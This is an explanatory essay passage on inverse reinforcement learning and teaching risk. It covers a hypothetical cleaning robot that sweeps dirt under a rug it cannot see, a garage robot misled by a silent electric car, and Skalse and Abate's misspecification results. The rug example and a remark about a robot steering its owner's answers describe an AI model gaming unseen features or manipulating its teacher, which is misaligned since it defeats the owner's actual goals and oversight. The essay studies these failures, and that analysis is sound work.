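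$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

Here *v* is a change that the learner can't see, and ρ is the most that such a change can matter to the teacher if its size is at most 1.

Suppose the owner cares about two features, each scored from 0 to 1: how clean the visible floor is, with a weight of 0.6, and how clean it is under the rug, with a weight of 0.8. The robot's camera sees only the visible floor, so the teaching risk is 0.8. The owner demonstrates by putting the dirt in the bin, which scores 1 on both features, for a total of 1.4. The robot sweeps the dirt under the rug, which scores 1 and 0, for a total of 0.6. As far as the robot can tell, it has matched the demonstration, but its total is 0.8 lower. If the owner cared only about the visible floor, the weights would be 1 and 0, the teaching risk would be zero, and the robot would lose nothing.

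In general, the learner may not match the teacher exactly even in its own view. If it is off by less than ε there, then

$$|\text{teacher's score} - \text{learner's score}| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho D,$$

where *D* is the greatest distance between the features that any two policies achieve, and σ measures how much the learner's view can shrink a difference that it does see. Practice can reduce ε, but it can't reduce ρ.

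A teacher who knows what the learner can't see may do better by not showing it the ideal behaviour. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five squares worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that knows only whether it is on the middle square. The ideal demonstration goes to the right-hand end and then moves back and forth between the two best squares. Going to the left-hand end looks the same to this learner, so it might end up on the two worst. If the teacher instead moves between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner may still pick the wrong side, but it loses much less.

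The better solution is to give the learner the missing feature, such as a sensor under the rug. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. On simulated grids, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. Learners also often did well despite a high teaching risk, so the bound based on that risk can be very pessimistic. Calculating the risk requires the teacher's true weights, so a teacher or designer can use it, but the learner can't use it to find out what it is missing.

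A learner's concept can also work perfectly until the world changes. Suppose a robot's owner has taught it never to close the garage door on a running car. Every car it has seen was noisy and gave off fumes when running, so it learned to recognise a running car by the noise. Then the owner buys an electric car. The robot hears nothing, decides the car is off, and closes the door as she starts to reverse.

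Closing the door on a silent car would have been fine if the owner was only worried about fumes, at least while the car stood still, but not if she was worried about driving into the door. The robot had made no mistakes before this failure, but it could not have learned from its lessons whether noise, fumes or being about to move mattered, because the three had always gone together in petrol cars.

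### How wrong can a model be?

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate could determine only whether an inferred reward was equivalent to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error by how differently the two reward functions rank the available policies.

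An algorithm can be wrong about how noisy people's choices are and still rank the policies correctly, as long as people choose better options more often in the way the standard models assume. Milli and colleagues found something similar for their robot, whose actions didn't depend on its estimate of how careless the person was.

Errors about patience are another matter. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a point one minute from now is worth 0.9 points today. Consider an odd reward that pays 900 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 for leaving a minute later, with a matching charge for staying longer. By the algorithm's reckoning, a visit is worth

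$$900 - 0.9 \times 1000 = 0.$$

This reward would therefore not change anyone's behaviour, and the algorithm can add it to its guess without fitting the evidence any worse. But if the true figure is 0.89, each visit is worth 10 points, which may outweigh everything else the owner cares about. Multiplying the reward by a thousand makes each visit worth 10,000. However small the error about patience, some reward of this kind makes the result badly wrong. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

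Skalse and Abate proved that the same problem arises with any error about how actions change the world. They also showed that, for a wide class of models, even a tiny difference between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction can cause it.

These are worst cases, and few people have wishes like the one in the kitchen example. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors are large. A designer could exclude strange rewards and might get a guarantee for the rest, but would have to be sure the true reward was still included. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them. So it is still worthwhile to model people's known quirks, such as their particular impatience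 about immediate rewards and their dislike of risk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued this effort in 2026 with work on people who are still learning what they like.

### Other teachers, and the same teacher again

Designers can get better models by studying many teachers. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that a learner's task is much easier if its starting assumptions match how people teach. Researchers can measure how people teach by running experiments in which they assign the goal themselves, as Ho and colleagues did with the cartoon dogs. They then know what each person was trying to teach and can record the signals that person gave.

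Suppose such a study finds that three quarters of owners praise good results and a quarter always encourage. A robot that starts from these figures rather than even odds learns more from an owner who says nothing when it uses the rug in front of her. The probability that she wants a clean flat rises to 0.83, compared with 0.75 before. A study might also reveal habits nobody had thought of, such as Dora's scolding, so that the robot's list of possible habits includes the true one.

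Knowing the goals in the study also rules out the exact opposites, at least for the people who took part. To extend this to a new owner, the robot has to assume that she resembles them. People who teach a goal because an experimenter gave it to them may not teach as they would at home. If Claras outnumber Doras by three to one in a study, the robot has better starting odds, but it still can't tell which of them it is working for. Learning a model of people from data is also hard in practice. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant difficulties when they tried to learn people's behaviour and their rewards in two separate steps.

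The robot can also ask its own teacher when circumstances change, since a change may separate goals that had always gone together. When the electric car arrives, one question about the garage door could settle what the robot couldn't learn from years of watching its owner use petrol cars. The robot would still have to interpret the answer, and avoid steering its owner towards an answer that suited the robot.

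A learner can ask for help with a change only if it notices the change. Learners that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, like the one Plaut and colleagues designed, judge familiarity by the features they have. If a robot recognises running cars by their noise and has seen hundreds of silent, parked cars in the garage, it will mistake a running electric car for another parked one and won't ask for help.
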